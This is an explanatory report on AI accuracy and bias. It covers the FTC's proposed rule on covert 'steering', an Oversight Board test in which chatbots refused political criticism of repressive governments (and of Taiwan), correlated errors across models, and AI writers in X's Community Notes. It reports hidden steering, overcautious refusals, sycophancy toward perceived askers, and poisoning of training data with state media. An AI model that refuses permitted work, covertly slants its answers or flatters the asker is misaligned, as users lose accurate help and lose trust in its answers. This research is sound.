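The Commission defines steering broadly, as directing a system towards objectives other than those users ask for or reasonably expect. The law firm Steptoe, in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, lists the motives the Commission has in mind, none of which excuses the company: a developer's own policy preferences, public pressure over politically sensitive answers, and state law. The main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". Hallucinations, the false statements a model produces because of its technical limits, do not count as steering.

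The legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Commission has used the same three-part test for deception since the 1980s. A company must have made a representation, left something out or engaged in a practice. This must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It must also be material, meaning it would affect what the consumer does or decides about the product. The Commission does not have to show that the company deceived any particular person, as the media-policy group Free Press (2026) acknowledges.

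Earlier AI cases concerned claims about what a product could do, such as DoNotPay's advertising of its chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer. Inside Privacy (2026), a legal blog, notes that the new theory instead concerns the objectives a company designs its system to pursue. The Commission argues that AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best possible output. It cites advertisements that call Grok "truth-seeking" and Claude "safe, accurate, and secure", and says users accept AI answers without further checking more than 90 per cent of the time. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the Commission took this figure from a Forbes column about research by Anthropic, which makes Claude.

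A company can avoid liability by telling users what its system prioritises. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026), the notice must be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough. A more surprising objective requires a more prominent notice. Steptoe notes that the Commission gives little guidance on what would meet this standard in practice.

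### One case under the test

Economists disagree about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Suppose a company advertises its assistant as "accurate on every subject" but secretly fine-tunes it to cite only studies that found no job losses.

The advertisement is a representation, and the company's silence about the fine-tuning is an omission. A reasonable user would probably take "accurate" to mean that the assistant tries to report the evidence as it stands, and so would be misled. The omission is material if users who knew about the fine-tuning would choose another assistant or check its answers elsewhere. The case doesn't depend on the assistant saying anything false, and every study it cites may be real. The theory is therefore one of the few legal answers to paltering, which is misleading people with true statements.

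The Commission would not object if the assistant had missed the other studies because its search tool worked badly. It would probably also not object if the chat screen displayed a notice that the assistant was designed to argue for a higher minimum wage.

The company's best defence would be that "accurate" is puffery, a boast too vague to prove or disprove. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, recall that in 2004 the FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because he saw no way to do so without evaluating the news itself. The Commission had acted in 1967 against the publisher of a health encyclopedia whose advertisements promised readers the answer to any health problem, but it could test that promise against medical evidence. If the Commission had only the assistant's answers, it would have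 to decide what a fair summary of the minimum-wage research looks like in order to show that they were slanted. If it also had an internal instruction to omit certain studies, it could compare that instruction with the advertisement instead.

### Colorado's law

Colorado's AI Act is the only state law that the Commission singles out. xAI sued to stop the original version on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law compelled AI developers to discriminate. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing it. Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May with a version due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The Commission says the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

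The Commission worries that a company could be liable when a customer uses the company's system in a way that produces discriminatory results, and that the company might quietly alter accurate outputs to avoid this. In the Commission's view, a state law that pushes a company into deceiving its customers conflicts with Section 5, so federal law pre-empts, or overrides, it by implication.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which all campaign on free expression and technology, reply in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the Commission has misdescribed the law. The new act covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers must supply documentation, and organisations that use the tools must notify the people affected. The act excludes systems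 not intended for such decisions, so it has little bearing on how a chatbot answers a question about history.

The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also disputes the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. Amazon once found that a recruiting tool it was developing was biased against women. Correcting a tool like that could improve its judgement of applicants. In other cases, a developer may have to give up some accuracy for more equal results, and the Commission's concern has more force there.

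The pre-emption claim seems legally weak. Conflict pre-emption applies only when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs the purposes of Congress. Steptoe suggests that a company could obey both by prominently telling users that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of their expectations. If so, disclosure, the Commission's own remedy, removes the first kind of conflict.

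A policy statement also has no legal force of its own. Public Knowledge describes the closest precedent, in which it was involved. In 2008 the Federal Communications Commission, a different agency, tried to enforce an internet policy statement against the cable company Comcast. An appeals court threw out the order because Congress had not given the agency the necessary authority.

### The case for the proposal

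The Commission's theory covers concealment and would leave companies free to hold opinions. A company could sell a socialist, Catholic or libertarian assistant as long as users could see what they were getting. DiResta asked for much the same openness after the Grok incident. The Commission could also act now, under a law that courts know well, against any company that markets AI to American consumers. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), makes the underlying argument that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as people rely on them for information.

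Szóka and colleagues oppose the proposal but agree that an assistant may be deceptive if it recommends products because of a hidden financial interest. The FTC already applies this principle to search engines that fail to label paid results. The principle would also cover some of the commercial incentives tested in *The Hidden Puppet Master*.

Szóka and colleagues doubt that the FTC can go much further. As they read the Supreme Court's decisions, speech counts as commercial only if the speaker has an economic motive, and the FTC has no power over other speech. The FTC maintains that a company's motives are irrelevant. If Szóka and colleagues are right, the FTC could not act against an owner who steers a chatbot purely out of political conviction, which is one of the cases people fear most.

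The theory also covers only what providers do on purpose. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies studies propaganda that governments plant in AI training data. She says in CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias* that the proposal does not address this problem.

### Who decides what is accurate

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that there is no unaltered model to measure steering against. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers have to train it further on people's judgements about which answers are better, and those judgements reflect values. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) predicts that companies will object that the Commission has not clearly defined terms like "accuracy", "objectivity" and "best output". The Commission concedes in a footnote that the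 exact line may be hard to draw, but says that forcing a system to put one ideological objective above everything else clearly crosses it. That standard would cover something as crude as Grok's South Africa prompt, but it helps much less with the minimum-wage assistant, which is one-sided on a single subject.

The three groups ask what people would think if an agency applied the same policy to newspapers. The agency would announce that newspapers claim to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or carry a disclaimer. Few Americans would call this consumer protection. The comparison is imperfect because a newspaper's slant is public and a chatbot's may not be. That difference is a reason to make chatbots easier to inspect, but it doesn't make a government agency a better judge of truth.

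The danger is clearest when the government is a party to the dispute. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded in December 2025 that vaccines do not cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now describes that conclusion as "not an evidence-based claim". If the Commission took the government's side, it could accuse a company of ideological steering for training its chatbot to follow the scientific evidence. A later administration could use the same power for the opposite purpose.

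The Commission might be able to influence companies without winning a case, or even bringing one. An investigation is expensive, and a company that cannot tell what the rule prohibits has reason to avoid anything that might break it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF call this jawboning, the use of official pressure to make private companies do what the government could not lawfully order. Such pressure would also reduce the benefit of having several providers, since all of them might adjust their answers to please the same agency.

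Critics see signs that the Commission would enforce the policy selectively. The Commission's examples include companies that put "equity" ahead of accuracy, but none from the political right. CyberScoop found that Anthropic, which has clashed with the Trump administration, appears more than half a dozen times in the footnotes, often as an example of ideological bias. The Commission does not mention Musk's interventions in Grok and cites the chatbot only for its advertising. Soon after Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, the Defense Department awarded xAI a $200 million contract. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, having called the company "woke". The dispute with Anthropic also concerned military uses of AI, so it doesn't prove that politics would decide whom the Commission investigates.

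The Commission offers little evidence of actual harm. The law firm BCLP, in *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, says all but one of the Commission's examples are hypothetical. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say the Commission cites no survey or complaint data to show what consumers expect from AI systems, although it requires companies to substantiate their own claims. Free Press, in *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026), accuses the Commission of trying to make itself "judge and jury over AI content".

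The Commission's main answer to these objections is that a company may keep its objectives if it discloses them honestly. America First Legal, a conservative group founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, urged the Commission to adopt the policy "in full". The group says that models from OpenAI and Anthropic treat liberal values as neutral, and that a reasonable consumer would not expect this from products advertised as useful and reliable. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think the disclosure option makes matters worse. Courts have allowed the government to require purely factual statements from companies, such as what data they used for training. But a notice that a company has placed ideology above accuracy would be closer to a forced confession, and many companies would dispute it.

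The Commission received more than 300 comments, most of them critical. Critics included the free-market Cato Institute and R Street, as well as Free Press on the left. A Democrat and a Republican in Congress asked the Commission to exempt work that prevents discrimination. In August 2026 the Commission was still considering the proposal. It has overreached before. Congress cut back its powers after it proposed in 1978 to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, as Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts.

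### Proving it without training records

To win a steering case, the Commission would have to show what a company designed its system to do. Slanted answers would not prove this, since a slant can also arise by accident in training. Chatbots' reluctance to criticise repressive governments, for example, could be deliberate or accidental.

Repeating outside tests after every update, much as Velez and colleagues suggest, could still narrow the explanations. An investigator could ask the assistant the minimum-wage question in hundreds of wordings, some sympathetic to each side, and record which studies it cited. If, for example, the share of answers omitting studies of job losses rose from 20 to 90 per cent after one update, while answers to other economic questions stayed the same, the change would look deliberate because it was so narrow. The company could still reply that it had lost access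 to a journal or adjusted a filter for another reason, and outsiders could not easily refute this.

The most useful evidence would be the company's fine-tuning examples, its instructions to the people who rated answers, its retrieval rules and its internal messages. The Commission has some power to obtain such information. PPC Land notes that in 2025 the Commission ordered seven chatbot companies to report on their safety practices, data handling and ways of making money. That inquiry was about children's safety, but the Commission could ask about steering in the same way. It would first need some reason to suspect a particular company, perhaps from outside tests or an employee. Even complete records might be ambiguous, since a company can describe a politically motivated change as an improvement in quality.

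Rules that require disclosure in advance would leave less to uncover afterwards. European law already requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Free Press wants independent researchers to have access to AI systems. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest making companies publish their system prompts. They think this requirement could survive a constitutional challenge because the text already exists and nobody has to characterise it. They cite a 2026 study in which 89 per cent of participants supported some degree of prompt transparency. If a company published a false prompt, the Commission could prove deception by comparing it with the real one, without judging whether any answer was true. It would still need other records to detect steering through fine-tuning or retrieval.

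## Ten chatbots tested for a shared political bias

The FTC's proposal would not address a bias that many companies' models share but none of the companies chose. Competition also does little to counter such a bias, because a person who doubts one chatbot gains nothing by asking another that shares it.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test of ten models from six companies for one possible blind spot, criticism of governments that punish their critics. When the Board asked for protest flyers and satirical poems, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about repressive countries and 14 per cent of those about freer ones.

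The Board is a panel of 20 experts that makes binding decisions about what may appear on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta, which owns those platforms, funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, and one of the ten models tested was Meta's. The trustees are separate from the company, and the Board says that Meta had no role in the research. Meta's model did not do well, which also counts against favouritism. But the Board has another interest in the subject, because it is trying to extend its influence beyond Meta, as Bell (2026) notes in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. Board member Nicolas Suzor, in *An Export We Don’t Want*, calls for independent experts to assess AI companies continuously, which is close to the work the Board already does.

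### How the Board ran the test

The Board chose five countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. It compared them with five that have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them: Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Both groups include monarchies, so a general reluctance to mock monarchs would not by itself produce a difference between them.

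For each country, the Board named four targets: a high office, the person holding it, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole. It gave each model seven requests about each target. Two were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three were for yes-or-no opinions on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two were for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. The Board repeated every request five times because a model's answers to the same request can vary. Technical failures reduced the number of responses from a possible 14,000 to 13,524.

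All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address in March 2026. They went directly to the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, with those services' content filters switched off. The results therefore describe the models that other companies build products on, which may behave differently in their makers' own apps.

The Board counted some responses as refusals even if they didn't contain the words "I can't", including flyers that praised their target or stayed neutral, limericks with nothing negative in them, and opinions that set out both sides without choosing one. People labelled 1,090 responses by these rules, and the Board used the labels to build an automatic classifier for each of the seven requests. The classifiers matched human judgement on 97 per cent of 390 new responses, and the Board found no pattern in their mistakes.

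### Which models refused, and about whom

The difference between 14 and 34 per cent is too large to be explained by chance. After allowing for variation between models, countries and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive countries. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only ten countries, and its confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1. The other requests showed no such gap. For both groups of countries, models declined to give an opinion 41 per cent of the time and refused the violent requests more than 90 per cent of the time.

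In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) found a refusal rate of 45 per cent for requests about China. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 per cent of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 47.5 per cent for the other permissive countries. National law can't explain that difference. The models may have learned to treat anything related to the dispute between China and Taiwan as sensitive.

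The average hides large differences between models. These are the rates for eight of the ten on flyers and limericks:

| Model | Company | Refused, permissive countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
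| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

The other two models were Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Five of the models in the table, from three American companies and one Chinese company, had gaps of 26 to 43 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers the Board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. It wrote none against Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or the king of Thailand, and sometimes replied that it did not produce such material about any political leader.

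Competition gave users an alternative, since anyone who wanted a flyer could have got one from Grok 4 Fast or Gemini 3 Flash. But they would have had to know which model to try, and they couldn't have judged by the company, because Google made both a model that never refused and one with a large gap. People who use a chatbot inside a bank's or a newspaper's website usually don't choose the model. A refusal is also easy to notice, whereas a user who gets a fluent answer with a fact left out has no reason to try another model.

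Results on the yes-or-no questions were more mixed. Models that answered were more likely to say that people should support the freer governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the repressive ones. DeepSeek-V3 favoured the authorities in all 60 of its opinions about China, while Grok 4 Fast did so in 2 per cent of its 60. A user who asked one of these models about China would have learned a great deal by also asking the other.

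### Possible causes

The Board says it cannot determine why the models behaved this way. The models may have absorbed attitudes from their training data, or companies may have made them cautious in later training, perhaps under legal or political pressure. The Board suspects that weak, inconsistent tendencies come from the data and firmer ones from later training. Suzor thinks inadequate checking by the companies could account for much of the effect without any deliberate censorship. Meta declined to comment to *Fortune*, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not reply.

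Concern for the user's safety is another possible cause. The flyer request began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned. A model could reasonably have assumed that a user asking about Thailand was in Bangkok and might go to prison for handing out the flyer, whatever the user's internet address. The limerick request mentioned no protest, and nearly all the models that refused anything refused limericks less often than flyers. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57 per cent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent for permissive countries. Several companies could have arrived at this caution separately, though the effect on a user in Brisbane would be much the same whatever the cause.

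There is better evidence that governments influence models through shared training data. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined public training data and tested commercial models. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, and traced material from China's state-coordinated media in it. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete distinctive phrases from such media 3 to nearly 10 per cent of the time, a sign that their training data included the material.

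Waight and colleagues tested whether such material changes a model's answers by giving extra training on 6,400 state-scripted news items to Llama 2, which had seen little or none of it. The retrained model gave a more pro-Beijing answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time. After 64,000 items, it described China as a democracy. The researchers could not repeat this on closed commercial models, so they asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2 per cent of the time for Claude Opus and 84 per cent for GPT-4o.

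This doesn't directly explain the Board's results, because the Board asked all its questions in English. But it shows how fierce competitors can end up with the same slant by collecting text from the same places. Tang's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots this way, but that they expect some to try.

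### The arithmetic of correlated failure

If three assistants each leave out a certain fact 20 per cent of the time, and their omissions are independent, all three will leave it out 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). A person who asks all three will therefore almost always learn the fact.

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a gap in the training data, makes all three assistants omit the fact 10 per cent of the time, while each still omits it 20 per cent of the time overall. In the other 90 per cent of cases, each omits it independently with probability *q*, where 0.1 + 0.9*q* = 0.2, so *q* = 1/9. All three then omit the fact with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1 per cent. That is more than twelve times as often as before, even though each assistant's own omission rate is the same.

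| Assistants asked | All omit the fact, if independent | All omit the fact, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

Adding assistants removes the independent omissions but not the shared ones. Testing each assistant separately would show the same 20 per cent in both situations, so the shared cause can be detected only by comparing the assistants case by case.

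By the Board's counts, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each refused 16 of 50 requests for flyers about the ten named leaders. If their refusals were unrelated, both models would refuse a request about a randomly chosen leader about 10 per cent of the time. The figure calculated from the counts is about 26 per cent, because the models mostly refused requests about the same leaders. The comparison is rough and the sample is tiny, but the two models come from rival companies.

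### How alike different models are

Researchers have measured shared failure more thoroughly on questions with known answers. The largest dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered 349 models, and a second covered 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models in the second dataset were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. Accurate models also made more similar mistakes than weak ones, even across companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

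*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts this similarity into an equivalent number of independent votes. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula gives the effective number of votes as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The correlation in the example of the three assistants is slightly higher, at 0.44.

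All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8 per cent. People also disagree on some of these items, so a "wrong" answer may be defensible. But human annotators scored 5.8 effective votes on the same measure, so the models were much more alike than people were.

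Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the rate at which both accept one is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

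The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The researchers applied this to 15 models, using simple detectors that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of detector, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The models' individual error rates mattered more than who had made them, so a more accurate second assistant may be more useful than one that is merely different.

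Comparing answers still has some value. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, and a majority vote (84.3 per cent correct) did worse than the best single model (90.5 per cent). But at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so someone who looked at all 15 answers would nearly always have seen the correct one, though they might not have recognised it. Disagreement between chatbots is therefore a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, but the fact that they agree is only weak evidence that it is right.

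Most political questions have no answer key, and the evidence on open-ended questions is less settled. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models open-ended requests such as writing a metaphor about time. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82 per cent, measured with software that compares the meaning of texts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look similar. Between 20 and 32 per cent of answers that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8, the level they took as the original paper's main threshold for convergence. But part of the effect remained after this correction. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent of responses compared time to a river. They also found that rewording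 the request reliably produced more variety, so users may be able to reduce this sameness themselves.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models from five companies all leaned left by default. On the questions that most divide Americans, their answers were closer to those of Democrats 75 to 82 per cent of the time. But the models moved sharply to the right when the person asking appeared to be conservative. Part of the shared lean may therefore be a shared tendency to give the answers the questioner seems to want. An audit with every question written in the same neutral voice, like the Board's, can miss this.

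### Four ways to spread control

Competition between firms is the form of decentralised control that already exists, and it costs governments little. Its weakness is that the firms buy, collect and generate similar data and watch one another's products. Their products can also draw on one another directly, as ChatGPT does when it cites Grokipedia.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numerical values, or weights, that training produced, so anyone with suitable computers can run and retrain the model. A provider cannot then secretly change a copy that somebody else is running. Three of the ten models the Board tested, Llama 4 Maverick and the two from DeepSeek, were open-weight. They refused 30 to 35 per cent of requests for critical material about restrictive countries, so publishing weights did not remove the bias, but it does let others study the bias and try to correct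 it. Waight and colleagues could run their training experiment on Llama 2 only because Meta had released its weights.

A publicly funded model would have no advertisers or shareholders to please, and its makers could publish the training data as well as the weights. One example is Apertus, which two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025. Outsiders can check such a model's data for state media or missing sources, which they can't do with a model like GPT-5.2. The risk is that the government paying for the model will want a say in its answers. Public broadcasters face the same problem, and the usual protection is a charter and a governing body that ministers cannot easily replace.

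The last form leaves the models unchanged and gives users a choice of filter. An independent organisation might offer software that sits between a person and several chatbots, selects or ranks their answers, and flags disagreements. One user could pick a filter from a newspaper and another from a church or a trade union. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a related but more ambitious idea, a personal AI that acts for its user and deals with other people's AI systems. Making a filter is cheap compared with training a model, so many groups could afford to do it. But a filter can't pass on what none of the models provides, and the Board warns that restrictions built into a model may be hard for later products to override. People may also choose filters that tell them what they already believe.

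### The case for decentralised control

The main argument for decentralised control is that a single centre gives a would-be manipulator only one thing to capture. Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that whoever owns a secret model through which all information passes can shape what people believe and censor at will. He also worries that safety rules allowing only licensed companies to build powerful models would put that power in fewer hands. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single organisation would probably test its systems less thoroughly than many outsiders would, and so would be easier for a deceptive AI to fool.

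Having several providers can protect against manipulation even if they are not fully independent. A government trying to hide a scandal by secretly pressuring companies would need every one of them to comply, and a single refusal could expose the rest. Deliberate steering also tends to be limited to one company, as with DeepSeek's answers on China or Grok's on South Africa, and rivals have little reason to copy it.

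Users can also leave, which gives providers a reason to behave well. A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues suggests caution about relying on this. Each of 20 employers interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model instead, about 20 per cent received none. Those applicants were free to apply elsewhere, but the other employers' models tended to reject them too.

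### Objections, and decentralisation under common rules

Spreading control also spreads dangerous capabilities. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, though sympathetic to decentralisation, lists biological weapons and cyberattacks among the risks. Someone could also remove a model's safeguards and use it to mass-produce propaganda. Llama 2 was tilted towards Beijing with 6,400 news items, which is a small amount of text for a government or a political party. In the Board's study, the two models that never refused to write a critical flyer or limerick were also the least likely to refuse the violent requests. Gemini 3 Flash justified violence against the authorities in 46 per cent of cases. A user who switches from a cautious model to a freer one for political satire may also get a model that is more willing to fulfil violent requests.

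Enforcement also becomes harder. The FTC could demand records from seven chatbot companies, but it could not do the same with thousands of people running altered copies of an open model, some of them anonymous or abroad. A developer that withdraws a faulty model from its own website cannot recall the copies.

Howard proposes regulating harmful uses and leaving development free. Anyone who used a model for something sensitive would have to disclose it, and anyone who did harm would be liable. Howard also expects wide access to help defenders, because many more experts could look for threats and fix them. This argument is more convincing for software flaws, which defenders can fix once, than for propaganda, which they have to answer each time for each audience.

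Decentralised systems also tend to become concentrated again. Howard explains that a company with a strong model can use it to build the next one faster, and that a popular product generates data that improves it and attracts more users. Open-weight models counteract this only while somebody rich enough to train them is willing to give them away. Osmonbekov notes that Meta's newer system, Muse Spark, is proprietary, unlike the Llama model the Board tested.

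Some advocates therefore want decentralisation within limits. In a Cosmos Institute essay quoted at length in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Alex Chalmers accepts that a few laboratories will keep making the most powerful models, but would spread control over how people use them. Professional bodies, universities and open-source communities would each set rules in the fields they understand, while states would handle the few problems that need central coordination, such as protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft. The laboratories would then have to satisfy many institutions and could not get their way by capturing one regulator.

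Chalmers's plan answers the objections about dangerous capabilities and enforcement better than the one about shared data. A medical association and a press council could both do their work well and still rely on models with the same gap. Closing that gap would require rules that address its common cause. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine-learning specialist whom Tang interviewed, suggests that developers stop counting thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent sources, and test models in several languages. The Board wants companies to disclose government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer. Public bodies that buy several AI systems as a precaution could also test them on the same questions and count how often all of them fail on the same one.

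Common rules about what models must say risk adding another shared cause of bias. Rules on disclosure and testing are safer in this respect because they leave providers free to disagree.

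## Community Notes with AI writers and human raters

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, spreads control over information among many volunteers. Some write short notes that correct or add context to other people's posts, and others rate those notes to decide which ones the public sees. Twitter (now X) started it in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar features.

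In September 2025, X began accepting Community Notes written by AI systems, while leaving the ratings to people. This made Community Notes a working example of keeping a human in the loop. AI systems now write most of the notes that the public sees, and most of those AI notes come from a few accounts that X runs.

### How a note reaches the public

Contributors must have a verified phone number, a clean record under the site's rules and at least six months of activity on X, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a note and links to a source. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as biased language.

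Every note starts with the status "needs more ratings", when only contributors can see it. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in practice a note needs at least 10 ratings to become "helpful" and at least 5 to become "not helpful". X shows helpful notes to everyone, directly under the post, but a note can lose its "helpful" status if later ratings go against it.

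X uses bridging, which means a note needs approval from people who usually disagree with one another. If a simple majority decided instead, the political camp with more volunteers could choose the corrections.

### The bridging formula

The core of the algorithm is a prediction of how each person will rate each note. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, set out the formula, which in words is:

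predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean reflects how generous raters are in general, and leniency is how much more or less generous one rater is than the rest. The software infers a number for each rater's viewpoint from the pattern of past ratings, without being given anyone's politics. In practice, negative numbers correspond to left-leaning raters and positive numbers to right-leaning ones.

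The software adjusts these numbers until its predictions fit the ratings people gave. It also applies a penalty that pulls each note's helpfulness towards zero. As a result, it attributes a note's popularity to shared viewpoints as far as it can, and counts only the remaining approval as helpfulness.

X shows a note when its helpfulness score is above 0.4. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) confirmed this in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* by running X's published code on its published ratings, in an analysis since extended to June 2026. No note that scored below 0.4 ended with the status "helpful". Their check covered the core formula and its main variants, which decide about 89 per cent of published notes.

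Suppose there are two raters, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and that the overall mean and both raters' leniency are zero.

| Note | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Prediction for rater at +1 | Prediction for rater at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 + (1 × 0) = 0.5 | 0.5 + (−1 × 0) = 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 + (1 × 0.8) = 0.9 | 0.1 + (−1 × 0.8) = −0.7 |

In this simplified example, a rating of −0.7 stands for strong disapproval, although nobody can actually give that rating. Suppose that ten raters at +1 and one at −1 judge both notes. The average predicted rating is about 0.75 for note B and 0.5 for note A, so a system based on averages would rank B higher. The bridging algorithm shows A because its helpfulness of 0.5 is above the threshold, and holds back B because its helpfulness is only 0.1.

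The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Each rating adds evidence that can outweigh the penalty, so a good note with 12 ratings may stay below 0.4 even though it would pass with 50.

### AI writers and human raters

In June 2025 Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed allowing AI systems to write notes but letting only humans rate them. They argued that people's trust in the programme depends much more on who rates the notes than on who writes them. In their view, AI could produce more notes faster, while people would still be better at breaking news, specialist subjects and judging how readers will understand a post.

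X adopted this division of labour and admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Anyone with a verified email address and phone number can register one. Before a writer's notes go to human raters, X runs automated checks on 50 of them for working links, abusive language and whether they address the post's claim without adding opinion. AI writers choose posts from feeds that X compiles, mainly from users' requests for notes and questions to Grok such as "is this true?". Raters can see that AI wrote the note.

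X also limits how many notes each AI writer can submit, based on the writer's success rate. This rate is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by the total. The main version of the calculation leaves out notes with too few ratings to judge. A writer with a rate of 10 per cent can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent can submit 500.

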